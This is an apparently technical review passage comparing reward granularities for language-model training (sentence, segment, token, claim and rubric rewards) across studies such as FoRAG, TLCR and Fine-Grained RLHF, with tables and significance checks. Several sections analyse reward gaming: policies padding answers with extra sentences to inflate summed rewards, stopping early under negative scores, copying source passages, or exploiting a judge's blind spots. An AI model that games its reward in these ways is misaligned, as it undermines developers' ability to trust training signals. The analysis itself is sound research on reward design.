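The sentence-level model did best on AlpacaEval for both policies, but for different reasons. The smaller policy gained 6.8 points over ordinary training, and still gained 5.7 when it received a single combined score. Most of its improvement therefore came from a better reward model, not from the timing of the rewards. The larger policy gained 6.4 points, but only 1.6 with the combined score. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the token-level model slightly beat the sentence-level one for the larger policy, by 63.8 to 63.0 per cent.

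The second row uses an ordinary reward model's outputs at sentence ends, although its training never constrained those outputs. This did badly with the 3B policy, as one would expect, but with the 8B policy it did about as well as ordinary training.

### Shorter segments and single tokens

Yin and colleagues let a language model decide where segments begin. Words inside a phrase are usually easy to predict from the words before them, while the start of a new phrase is harder. They measure this uncertainty by entropy:

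entropy = −sum over possible next tokens of p × ln p

Yin and colleagues start a new segment wherever the starting model's entropy exceeds 1.75, which gives segments of one to around twenty tokens. They average the segment scores to fit whole-answer preferences. During policy training, they spread each segment's score evenly over its tokens, which delivers the reward sooner without changing the total.

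They compared four units on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. In both benchmarks, a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a stronger reference model, so the win rates are lower than those Qiu and colleagues reported. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Unit scored | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
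| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| "Sentence" | 25.6% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that finer units do not always help, and that sentences and tokens generally do no better than whole answers. But their "sentences" also end at commas, colons and semicolons, so many are only clauses, and the result does not contradict Qiu and colleagues'. Token rewards did worse than whole-answer rewards on Arena-Hard with this model, but better with two others. With Llama 3 8B, for example, the win rate was 26.0 per cent with token rewards and 18.7 per cent with whole-answer rewards. Yang and colleagues reported a similar gain for an 8B Llama 3.1 model in a January 2025 update, from 36.6 to 49.3 per cent.

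Taking an ordinary reward model's scores partway through an answer failed badly, as it had with Qiu and colleagues' smaller policy. It cut the corrected AlpacaEval score to 14.4 per cent, below the untrained policy's 18.9 per cent. When Yin and colleagues combined their segment scores into one reward, the policy scored 27.2 per cent, practically the same as with ordinary training. The benefit here came from delivering the reward in pieces, as it mostly did with Qiu and colleagues' larger policy. A better reward model and better timing of rewards can evidently each help, but these experiments do not show when each will.

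*TLCR* (2024) creates token labels, which avoids the problem of inferring fine scores. GPT-4 receives a preferred and a rejected answer and rewrites the rejected one with as few changes as possible. Software then compares the rewrite with the original and labels the tokens that GPT-4 removed or replaced as negative, those it inserted as positive, and the rest as neutral. For the Eiffel Tower answer, "500" would be negative and "330" positive. A classifier learns from these labels to estimate the probability p that a token is good, and the policy receives a reward of 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1.

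With Llama 2 7B, this scored 5.04 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 marks, against 4.68 for PPO with whole-answer rewards. Fixed rewards of −1, 0 and 1 gave 4.89, so most of the gain came from having token labels and a smaller part from the graded scores. An ordinary reward model trained on pairs of rejected and rewritten answers led to a score of only 4.21, which suggests that GPT-4's edits alone do not explain the improvement. The classifier matched held-out labels 81.4 per cent of the time, but those labels also came from GPT-4's edits, so neither the training nor this check would reveal an error that GPT-4 missed.

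All these policy benchmarks give only indirect evidence about factual quality, because they measure which answers a language model prefers rather than how many of the statements are true.

### When more sentences earn more reward

Adding up segment scores gives the policy an incentive, absent with a single score, to pad an answer with slightly worse sentences. Three sentences that score 0.9 each total 2.7, while six that score 0.8 each total 4.8. The drift penalty may not prevent this, because with β = 0.1, drift would have to rise by 21 to cancel the extra 2.1 points.

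Negative scores have the opposite effect. If every sentence scores −0.2, three sentences total −0.6 and six total −1.2, so the policy scores higher by stopping early. *TLCR* tested both effects directly. With all negative token rewards removed, the policy wrote longer answers to collect more positive ones, and with the positive rewards removed, it wrote shorter answers. In both cases the policy drifted much further from the starting model.

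Qiu and colleagues' token-level reward model may show the same effect. The 3B policy trained with it wrote answers nearly five times as long as those from the policy trained on whole-answer scores, but did not win more comparisons. Rewards for separate reasoning steps can also encourage extra steps.

Several remedies change how the scores add up:

| Rule | Three sentences at 0.9 | Six sentences at 0.8 |
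|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Subtract 0.85 from each score, then sum | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| Subtract 0.6 from each score, then sum | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Divide a fixed budget of 1 among the sentences | 1 | 1 |

Averaging sentence scores removes the reward for padding but introduces one for leaving things out. A single sentence scored 0.95 beats three scored 0.9 each, even if the other two contain facts that the reader needs. Yin and colleagues average segment scores when they train the reward model, but their policy maximises the sum, so averaging during reward model training does not by itself remove the incentive to pad.

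They rely on centring for that. Centring subtracts a typical score from each segment's score, so that an ordinary segment earns about nothing. In the example, the subtracted value has to be above 0.7, because below that the six weaker sentences still earn more. A value fixed before training can also become too low as the policy improves, because more of its sentences will score above it.

Typical scores depend on position as well. If p is a segment's position as a fraction of the answer, Yin and colleagues estimate the mean at that position as

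mean(p) = a × ln p + b

They fit a and b to existing answers, estimate the standard deviation in the same way, then subtract the mean from each score and divide by the standard deviation. This normalisation mattered more than the choice of segments. With it, the corrected AlpacaEval score was 31.1 per cent, compared with 27.1 per cent for whole-answer rewards. The score was only 19.6 per cent without any normalisation, and 17.3 per cent with one mean and standard deviation for all segments. A comparison of segment sizes can therefore depend on how carefully the researchers scaled the rewards.

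A fixed budget instead gives the answer one total reward, which is divided among its sentences. Unweighted score differences work the same way, since they always add up to the last output minus the first. The budget stops the policy from getting more reward just by adding sentences, but it cannot correct a whole-answer reward model that scores answers higher for being longer.

### Dividing up a score that already exists

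The method in *S2T-RLHF* uses such a budget and leaves the whole-answer reward model unchanged. Software replaces each sentence with alternative versions and records how the answer's score changes. From these changes it estimates each sentence's influence, u, with a rule from bargaining theory that favours a balanced division:

reward for a sentence = its u / sum of all u × score of the answer

A small network then divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, again in shares that add up to 1. The paper argues that deriving token rewards directly from one overall score amplifies the noise in that score, and that dividing the score among sentences first is steadier.

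The researchers tested this by training Gemma 2 9B. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the full method won about 53 per cent of comparisons with ordinary training and lost 36.5 per cent, with the rest tied. It also beat the version with only sentence shares by 54.5 to 35.4 per cent, and the version with only token shares by about 49 to 42 per cent. By this judge, token shares came closer to the full method than sentence shares did, which does not fit well with the argument for sentences. With a reward model as the judge, sentence shares came closer. Stability is a stronger argument for sentences, since the token-only version was more prone to problems early in training at high learning rates.

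Because the shares are never negative, the method can change how much each sentence gains or loses, but it cannot reward one sentence and penalise another in the same answer. This limits what it can teach about facts. If the Eiffel Tower answer gets a positive score, the sentence with the wrong height also gets a positive reward, though perhaps a small one.

P2T, short for "process-to-token", starts from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, derive token rewards from it without training another reward model. They define a token's influence as the change in the step's score when a meaningless padding token takes its place. Testing every replacement would be slow, so they estimate all the influences at once from the gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes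 in the input:

influence ≈ gradient · (token's vector − padding token's vector)

The vectors are the lists of numbers by which the reward model represents the tokens. Each token then receives

step score × (1 + 0.5 × its share of the step's total influence)

The shares ignore the sign of the influence. In a step with a negative score, the most influential token gets the largest penalty, even if it raised the score. Wu, Tan and colleagues tried a version that takes the sign into account, which did worse.

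They added these rewards to GRPO, an algorithm that compares each answer with other answers to the same question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0 per cent with a reward for the final result only, 50.6 per cent when every token also received its step's score, and 53.8 per cent with P2T. On a different model and a mix of mathematics and programming, P2T reached 40.7 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for SPRO and 36.0 per cent for PRIME, two other methods that reward tokens.

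The gain from 50.6 to 53.8 per cent is surprisingly large for such a small change in the rewards. The shares in a step add up to 1, so if a step has 50 equally influential tokens, each receives only 1 per cent more than the step's score. The method can change a token's reward substantially only where a few tokens hold most of the influence. Wu, Tan and colleagues also found that the choice of process reward model mattered. P2T reached 53.8, 52.4 and 50.0 per cent with three different ones. The last figure is slightly below the 50.6 per cent that the best of the three achieved when every token received its step's score.

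## Six combinations of evaluation and reward-model granularity compared

FoRAG (Cai et al., 2024) compares six combinations of labels and reward models. It uses labels for whole answers, sentences and claims, and trains two kinds of reward model on each. Other comparisons of sentence-level and token-level reward models usually use the same labels for all the models. FoRAG also measures how many answers contain factual errors, whereas most other comparisons measure which answers a judge prefers.

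### The system before factuality training

FoRAG finds web pages with a search engine, extracts relevant passages, and uses a language model to write a long answer from them. The six-way comparison used Llama2-7B-chat, a 2023 model that is weak by current standards.

Cai and colleagues first used answers by GPT-4 to train the model to draft an outline and then expand it. GPT-4 rated 98 per cent of the resulting English answers as coherent, compared with 52 per cent for a version trained without outlines. But the average English answer grew from 186 to 424 tokens, and the share of answers without a factual error fell from 87.5 to 79.8 per cent in English and from 80.9 to 65.8 per cent in Chinese. The reward models were therefore applied to a policy that the outlines had made less factual, and were needed partly to correct this.

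Cai and colleagues trained the policy with PPO. They used the starting model's answer to the same question as a baseline, subtracting its reward-model score from each score, so the policy was rewarded only for improving on that answer.

### The loss for each combination

In the table, s is the reward model's score for an answer, and sᵢ is its score for sentence i. The labels y and yᵢ are 1 for factual and 0 for not factual, and mᵢ is the label made from the claims in sentence i. A token model first combines its token scores t into one number, f(t) for an answer or f(tᵢ) for a sentence.

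| Reward model | Whole-answer labels | Sentence labels | Claim labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | log loss(s, y) | sum of log loss(sᵢ, yᵢ) | sum of (sᵢ − mᵢ)² |
| Token | log loss(f(t), y) | sum of log loss(f(tᵢ), yᵢ) | sum of (f(tᵢ) − mᵢ)² |

Cai and colleagues caption their version of this table as showing the reward models' training losses, but every entry is a formula. They report no measured losses for any of the six models, so readers can't check from their results whether the models with lower losses produced more factual policies.

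Suppose a segment model scores the three sentences of the Eiffel Tower answer 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The sentence labels are 1, 0 and 1, so the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6 − ln 0.8 = 0.84. With averaged claim labels of 1, 0.5 and 1, the squared-error loss is 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.06. The second loss is smaller mainly because it uses a different formula.

Squared error suits averaged claim labels, which can be fractions. Log loss has one expression for true sentences and another for false ones. If half of a sentence's claims are true, each expression can be given a weight of 0.5. The best prediction is then 0.5, but the loss at that prediction is still 0.69. Squared error falls to 0 there, so it is more convenient. If Cai and colleagues had labelled each sentence with the minimum of its claim labels, every label would be 0 or 1 and ordinary log loss would work. They do not say which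 rule they used in the final runs, though squared error implies averaging.

The claim and sentence columns thus differ in their loss as well as their labels, which could explain some of the difference between their results. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than squared error does. For example, a score of 0.99 for a false sentence gives a loss of 4.6 under log loss and 0.98 under squared error.

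Cai and colleagues call the segment models "sequence-level". These models give one score per answer only when the labels cover whole answers. With sentence or claim labels, each sentence counts as a sequence and gets its own score.

Moving from whole-answer to sentence labels changes two things. The reward model learns from more detailed labels, and the policy receives a reward at the end of every sentence instead of one at the end of the answer. Either change could make the policy more factual. To separate their effects, one could train a reward model on sentence labels but combine its scores into a single reward for the policy, much as Yin and colleagues did with their segment scores.

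The token row has a similar complication, because the only formula Cai and colleagues give for the policy's reward places scores at the ends of segments. If they also used it for the token models, the policy never received rewards for individual tokens, and the row tests only another way of calculating a sentence's or answer's score.

### Factuality results

The Chinese test has 398 questions from WebCPM, a dataset of questions with web passages. The English test has 272 questions from the demonstration website of WebGPT, OpenAI's earlier web-browsing system. The table shows how many answers GPT-4 judged free of factual errors, calculated by multiplying the published shares by the number of questions.

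| Reward model | Labels | WebCPM (of 398) | WebGPT (of 272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 262 (65.8%) | 217 (79.8%) |
| Segment | Whole answer | 301 (75.6%) | 231 (84.9%) |
| Segment | Sentence | 321 (80.7%) | 239 (87.9%) |
| Segment | Claim | 327 (82.2%) | 242 (89.0%) |
| Token | Whole answer | 288 (72.4%) | 228 (83.8%) |
| Token | Sentence | 311 (78.1%) | 234 (86.0%) |
| Token | Claim | 313 (78.6%) | 237 (87.1%) |

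With the segment model, even whole-answer labels added 39 factual answers in Chinese and 14 in English. Sentence labels added another 20 and 8, and claim labels added only 6 and 3 more.

Sentence labels removed 55 per cent of the failures among sentences in the Chinese answers, but only 43 per cent of the failures among whole answers. In the starting model's answers, 6.6 per cent of sentences failed. Whole-answer labels cut this to 4.7 per cent, sentence labels to 3.0 and claim labels to 2.7. The larger reduction among sentences makes sense because a policy trained on sentence labels gets a higher reward for fixing one of two errors in an answer, even though the answer still fails.

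Chinese answers averaged 608 to 625 tokens after training, compared with 613 before, and English answers grew slightly, so the policies did not become more factual by writing less. Coherence and helpfulness scores stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the starting model's.

Cai and colleagues also tried two methods without a reward model. Training only on answers that had passed the factuality check gave 270 factual answers in Chinese and 213 in English. The English result was below the starting model's. "Unlikelihood" training, which makes factual answers more probable and faulty ones less probable, gave 290 in Chinese and 229 in English. The token model with whole-answer labels scored slightly below unlikelihood training on both tests, although Cai and colleagues write that their method beats both alternatives at every granularity.

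None of the six policies was as factual as a version of FoRAG without outlines, which reached 86.2 per cent in Chinese and 89.7 per cent in English after factuality training. However, that version's answers were shorter and much less coherent. FoRAG's reported win over WebGPT, a model 24 times as large, also looks narrow on factuality. Its best policy gave 242 factual answers and WebGPT gave 240, though FoRAG's answers were about twice as long and so had more room for errors.

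### How much could be chance

All the policies answered the same questions, so a paired test is the natural way to compare them. McNemar's exact test, which Amatya and colleagues used to compare factuality methods, counts only the questions on which one policy passed and the other failed. If the two policies are equally good, each should pass about half of these questions.

Cai and colleagues do not report how many such questions there were, but the test still shows what would have to be true for each gap to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level:

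| Change in labels, segment models | Gain | Significant if the verdicts differ on |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer to sentence, Chinese | 20 | at most about 90 of 398 questions |
| Whole answer to sentence, English | 8 | at most 12 of 272 questions |
| Sentence to claim, Chinese | 6 | exactly 6 questions |
| Sentence to claim, English | 3 | no possible number |

If the two policies' errors in the first row were unrelated, their verdicts would differ on about 137 questions, too many for the 20-answer gain to be significant. The policies probably share some errors, because a hard question or a poor set of web pages can cause errors in both, and shared errors would lower that number. The gain may therefore be significant, but we can't tell from the published numbers. The gains from claim labels are almost certainly not significant on their own. The 6-answer gain would be significant only if the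 claim-trained policy succeeded on every question where the two verdicts differed.

Claim labels beat sentence labels, which beat whole-answer labels, in both languages and with both kinds of reward model. This consistency adds some support, but less than four separate experiments would, because the comparisons share training labels and test questions.

The test also accounts only for chance in which questions were sampled. Reinforcement learning produces somewhat different policies when repeated with different random seeds, and Cai and colleagues report no repeat runs. This variation could easily account for a difference of six answers. They also ran the six-way comparison on only one language model. On a second, ChatGLM2-6B, they tested factuality training with and without outlines but did not compare units. With outlines, the share of factual answers rose from 60.6 to 77.4 per cent in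 Chinese and from 59.9 to 76.1 per cent in English. Without outlines, it rose from 76.1 to 80.7 per cent in Chinese and from 78.7 to 85.7 per cent in English. These results support factuality training in general but provide little evidence about the choice of unit.

Later studies do not fill the gap. Amatya and colleagues reproduced five other methods but not FoRAG. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which rewards factual sentences partly based on counts from a text corpus, cites FoRAG but treats FSPO, another sentence-level method, as its closest competitor.

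Sentence labels probably work better than whole-answer labels in this set-up, but any advantage of claim labels over sentence labels is small and unproven.

### Why the token models did worse

With the same labels, token models produced 10 to 14 fewer factual answers than segment models in Chinese and 3 to 5 fewer in English. Cai and colleagues suggest that the length of the texts "may make token-level modeling over-fit", which means that the model learns accidental details of its training examples and predicts new ones badly. Their explanation is plausible, since a token model can change hundreds of scores to match a single label, but they offer no evidence for it.

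The opposite problem, underfitting, is at least as plausible. Cai and colleagues do not say how they combined token scores, but they took the method from Yang and colleagues, whose best summaries came from averaging. Averaging limits what a left-to-right model can express. For example, if each word is a token, "It opened in 1889 and is 500 metres tall" and the corrected version, which gives 330 metres, share their first six tokens. The model must give those tokens the same scores in both sentences, so only the last three scores can differ. If token scores range from 0 to 1, the averages can differ by at most 3/9 = 0.33, although the labels are 0 and 1. The best compromise is 0.33 for the false sentence and 0.67 for the true one, which leaves a log loss of 0.41 on each. A segment model scores the sentence at its end, after the error, so it can bring both losses close to 0.

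Measuring losses would show which explanation is right. An overfitted token model would have a low loss on its training answers and a much higher loss on new ones, while an underfitted one would have a high loss on both. The token model's loss can be compared fairly with the segment model's within each column of the loss table, because the two models share the same labels and the same kind of loss. Training on more labelled answers would be another test. It should shrink the token models' deficit if they overfit, but would do little about the limit that averaging imposes.

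The results do not fit either explanation especially well. With whole-answer labels, a Chinese token model has to combine about 600 token scores into one number, far more than with sentence labels. If length were the problem, whether through overfitting or averaging, token models should have been furthest behind with whole-answer labels. In Chinese, they were 13 answers behind with whole-answer labels, 10 with sentence labels and 14 with claim labels. Differences this small could be noise, so they are only weak evidence against a role for length.

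Token models can also score text inconsistently. Yin and colleagues found one that gave high scores to some fragments of a word but not to others, and that still rewarded a sentence when the policy repeated it. A policy that exploited the repeated reward would write repetitive answers. Cai and colleagues' token-trained policies did not appear to do this, since their answers were about as long and coherent as those of the other policies.

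Token rewards can outperform whole-answer rewards, as they did on two 8B Llama models in tests of which answers a judge preferred. Yang and colleagues, who reported those gains, still consider token-level training too fine-grained and recommend longer segments. Token rewards may also be a poor choice for factuality.

### Whether similar judges inflate the gains

GPT-4 produced the test scores by checking each answer's sentences against the web passages, following the method of Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) in *FELM*, a benchmark for systems that detect factual errors. Cai and colleagues do not name the judge that produced the training labels. If it was also GPT-4, or a model that judges similarly, the reward models learned to predict GPT-4's verdicts, including its mistakes. The policy could then improve its test score by avoiding whatever GPT-4 marks as an error, even where GPT-4 is wrong.

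This could favour finer labels. Sentence labels have the same form as the verdicts in the test and show in detail what the judge rejects. A whole-answer label gives only vague information about the judge's tendencies and the facts. Claim labels are a partial counterexample, since they differ in form from the test's verdicts but did at least as well as sentence labels. They may have been more accurate, since Chen and colleagues found that systems that check single claims were the most effective at detecting errors.

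This concern matters because the judge is wrong fairly often. Chen and colleagues tested three models on FELM, whose questions range from world knowledge to mathematics, and GPT-4 was the best at finding faulty segments. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and on faulty segments, was only 67.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

A closer test comes from *Face4RAG* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with FoRAG. Human experts checked 1,200 Chinese answers that six language models had written from reference passages. GPT-4, using the FELM method with translated instructions, judged 55 per cent of the answers correctly. A judge that passed every answer would have done better, because 63 per cent were consistent with the passages. For FoRAG, Cai and colleagues wrote their own instructions, and their judge agreed with people on 77 per cent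 of whole answers in a different sample, so FoRAG's test scores are probably more reliable than the FELM result suggests.

The kinds of error a judge misses also matter. Xu and colleagues planted errors in another set of answers, and the FELM-style judge caught 99 per cent of direct contradictions of the passages but only 42 per cent of statements that the passages did not support. Unsupported statements were the most common fault in the six models' answers, occurring in 74 per cent of the faulty ones. If FoRAG's judges had the same weakness, a policy could learn to avoid contradictions while still adding unsupported details, and the test would overstate its progress.

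Splitting text into claims can create a further gap by removing the links between statements. Xu and colleagues' own judge, which normally keeps logically connected sentences together, caught 93 per cent of planted causal errors, but only 32 per cent when the text was split by a conventional method. A reward model trained on claim labels might therefore learn very little about false causal links. The sentence-by-sentence test might not reveal this problem, since the FELM-style judge caught only 43 per cent of these errors.

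Human checks of the answers from all six policies would show how much of each gain is real. Cai and colleagues' annotators checked 200 Chinese examples, but the paper doesn't report agreement separately for each policy, so the published figures cannot show whether GPT-4 was more lenient towards policies trained on finer labels.

### Training time

Finer labels made training considerably slower. These are the hours that Cai and colleagues report:

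| Labels | Segment reward model | Policy | Total, segment | Total, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 1.1 | 32.0 | 33.1 | 34.1 |
| Sentence | 4.6 | 45.6 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Claim | 5.1 | 50.4 | 55.5 | 58.0 |

With segment models, sentence labels took 17.1 hours more than whole-answer labels and gave 28 more factual answers over the two tests. Claim labels took another 5.3 hours and gave another 9 factual answers. Most of the extra time went into training the policy, because scoring sentences one by one slowed it down.

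It is less clear why policy training took 4.8 hours longer with claim labels than with sentence labels. Cai and colleagues describe both reward models as giving one score per sentence, and the policies wrote answers of almost the same length. The extra time may reflect details of the software or hardware. If so, claim labels don't necessarily slow policy training.

The table leaves out labeling, which is where claims require the most work. A language model has to split every sentence into claims and then check each one. But developers need to label the data only once and can reuse it for several training runs.

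Cai and colleagues also did not compare the methods at equal training time. Training the policy with whole-answer labels took about two thirds as long as with sentence labels. Using the remaining 17 hours to train it for longer or on more questions might have closed some of the 20-answer gap.

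## One overall score or separate scores for several criteria

FoRAG's reward models judge only factuality, but a useful answer also has to address the question and cover the important points. Developers can use one overall score for all of these qualities, or have each criterion scored separately and add up the scores. Separate scores show what is wrong with an answer, but developers have to choose the criteria and how much weight to give each one.

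### What the weights decide

The weights in the usual weighted sum determine how large a gain in completeness must be to offset a loss in factuality. For example, they determine whether the Eiffel Tower answer, which is relevant and complete but gives the wrong height, scores higher than a shorter answer that is factual and relevant but incomplete.

| Weights for factuality, relevance, completeness | Complete, wrong height | Correct, incomplete |
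|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A policy would learn to leave out doubtful details under the first set of weights and to guess under the second. The separate judgements are the same in both rows, so they cannot show which weights are right. Choosing the weights requires either overall judgements or a decision by the developer.

An overall verdict leaves the weighing to the judge, but it says little about any one criterion. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyses a judge who compares two answers as a whole. In effect the judge responds to

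w × difference on one criterion + contribution of all the other criteria

With K equally important criteria, each has weight w = 1/K, and the information that an overall comparison gives about one criterion is proportional to 1/K², because information from a noisy measurement grows with the square of the signal. With ten criteria, an overall comparison gives about a hundredth as much information about factuality as a direct comparison on factuality would. This analysis is informal. It treats the other criteria as noise, which is reasonable if the reward model has to learn factuality, but not if the developer wants overall quality, because the other criteria are then part of what the judge should measure.

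### Rewarding each sentence for toxicity

Wu and colleagues tested their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, in two experiments. The first had only one criterion, toxicity, so it tested the timing of the reward and not the number of criteria. GPT-2 large, a 2019 model, continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web that tend to draw offensive text from language models. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, scored the text from 0 to 1. One policy received 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence:

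reward for a sentence = toxicity before the sentence − toxicity after it

These rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so both policies were maximising essentially the same total.

| Policy | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four continuations of each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. All figures are averages over three training runs.

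The gain is large given that the texts had at most 48 tokens, enough for only a few sentences. Wu and colleagues tuned the two policies separately and chose a drift penalty of 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for sentence rewards. A stronger penalty raises toxicity, so it may explain part of the gap. But it also keeps the text fluent, and the whole-text policy was the less fluent of the two even with the stronger penalty. A more serious limitation is that Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so the test would miss any toxic text that Perspective fails to detect.

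### Three reward models for long answers

In the second experiment, T5-large answered ambiguous factual questions using Wikipedia passages. Wu and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers. Annotators then marked errors in its answers to about 2,800 other questions, and the researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error.

| Criterion | Unit scored | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
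| Relevance (also covers repetition and incoherence) | Part of a sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 |
| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 |

They compared the resulting policy with one whose single reward model was trained on annotators' overall preferences. On 200 test questions, annotators rated the fine-grained policy's answer better overall on 61 (30.5 per cent), worse on 49 (24.5 per cent) and tied on 90 (45 per cent). Two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this wide nearly 30 per cent of the time, so the overall advantage is unproven. The test favoured the other policy, though, because its reward model had learned from the same kind of overall judgement.

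The evidence on separate criteria is stronger. The fine-grained policy won 39 comparisons on completeness and lost 19, which would happen by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. Annotators also found fewer factual errors in its answers. The factuality reward model passed 74.9 per cent of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1 per cent after training on overall preferences and 81.6 per cent after fine-grained training. The last figure is probably too high, because that policy was trained on the same reward model's scores, but the annotators ranked the three policies in the same order. Training on overall preferences therefore also improved factuality.

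Marking errors for the fine-grained feedback took annotators no longer than comparing answers, and less than half the 15 minutes or so it took to write one. Using three reward models added about 1 per cent to training time. The fine-grained policy gave more factual and complete answers than a T5-large trained on human-written answers to all the training questions.

However, the two policies differed in three ways: the number of criteria, the unit that received a score, and the use of marked errors instead of preferences. Wu and colleagues did not train a policy on the sum of the three scores, given once at the end of the answer. Their result therefore supports the three changes together but does not show how much the separate criteria contributed.

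### Why the four accuracies are hard to compare

Each reward model's accuracy has to be set against what a trivial method would score on the same task.

| Reward model | Task | Accuracy | Trivial method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Label part of a sentence | 69.6% | 52.2% | 17.4 |
| Factuality | Label a sentence | 77.8% | 68.1% | 9.7 |
| Completeness | Choose between two answers | 70.9% | 50% | 20.9 |
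| Overall preference | Choose between two answers | 57.2% | 50% | 7.2 |

For the first two rows, the trivial method always predicts "no error". Its accuracy is the share of such labels in the training data, which may differ slightly from the share in the held-out data. The factuality model has the highest accuracy, but it beats the trivial method by less than the relevance model does because most sentences are factual. The two models are about equally good at finding errors, with F1 scores of 67.5 and 68.5.

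Only the last two rows involve the same kind of task. The overall-preference model did worse although it had 14,981 training pairs and the completeness model had 6,821, so a shortage of data does not explain its low accuracy. But software, not people, chose the winner in each completeness pair, by comparing the passage sentences each answer drew on with those behind a corrected answer. A fixed rule produces more consistent labels than human taste does, which makes them easier to predict. The gap of almost 14 points could come from the narrower criterion, the more consistent labels or both.

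### Criteria that compete

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight on relevance while keeping the other two weights fixed. The scores in this table and the next come from the reward models themselves.

| Weight on relevance | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
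| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

The way the reward is calculated explains much of this. A true but irrelevant sentence gets 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight once for each irrelevant part, where parts end at commas and semicolons. With two such parts, it gets 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1 at the lowest weight, −0.1 at the middle weight and −0.3 at the highest. Adding such a two-part sentence raises the reward only at the lowest weight. A policy trained with that weight can copy true sentences from the passages, which raises its factuality score without making it better at answering the question.

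Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects, measured here on a different set of questions.

| Reward models used | Parts judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

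The policy copied long stretches of the passages when it was trained without the relevance model. Without the factuality model, it answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.2 had made answers more factual, but removing the relevance model made them less factual. Developers therefore can't reliably predict the effect of a large change in a weight from the effect of a small one, and have to find good weights by trial. Wu and colleagues used a grid search, which requires training a policy for each combination of weights.

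### Overall ratings against attributes of images

Weights can also come from data. Collins and colleagues built image reward models that calculate an overall rating as a weighted sum of up to twelve attributes, and the models learned the weights from people's overall ratings. Eight of the attributes concerned the image itself, such as "distorted" and "captivating", and four concerned how well it matched the prompt's nouns, adjectives, verbs and relations. Nine people rated each image from 1 to 4 for a purpose such as a phone background or a slide, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

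Even with all twelve attributes, these models predicted ratings less well than the direct model. One likely reason is that the weighted sum includes only the twelve attribute scores, so it leaves out anything else people liked or disliked about an image.

The direct model predicted past ratings better than the twelve-attribute model, but its lead disappeared in a more practical test. Collins and colleagues had each model pick the best of several new images, then asked people to compare the picks. People preferred the direct model's pick 25.6 per cent of the time and the attribute model's 24.9 per cent, and were unsure 49.5 per cent of the time.

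The choice of attributes strongly affected the results of the controlled experiment. Its artificial ratings came from a decision tree that labeled each image good or bad based on three attributes: whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. The attribute-based reward model outperformed the direct model by about the same margin whether it used these three attributes or all eight, but it did far worse than the direct model when it used only the other five.

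In the controlled experiment, the AI system's attribute labels were correct by definition because the decision tree used them. In the first experiment, the system's idea of "captivating" may have differed from people's. The weighted sum may also have been too crude for human taste. For instance, a badly distorted image may be useless however bright it is, and a weighted sum cannot express that. The weighted sum worked in the controlled experiment, but three yes/no checks are probably much easier to imitate than a person's opinion. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence against attributes in general and better evidence against attributes chosen without knowing what people care about.

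### Criteria written for each question

Since 2025, many researchers have tried to solve the problem of choosing criteria with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with a reference answer as a guide. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, marked each item as passed or failed, and the policy received

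reward = total weight of passed items / total weight of all items

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfalls", which are mistakes to avoid, had 0.9.

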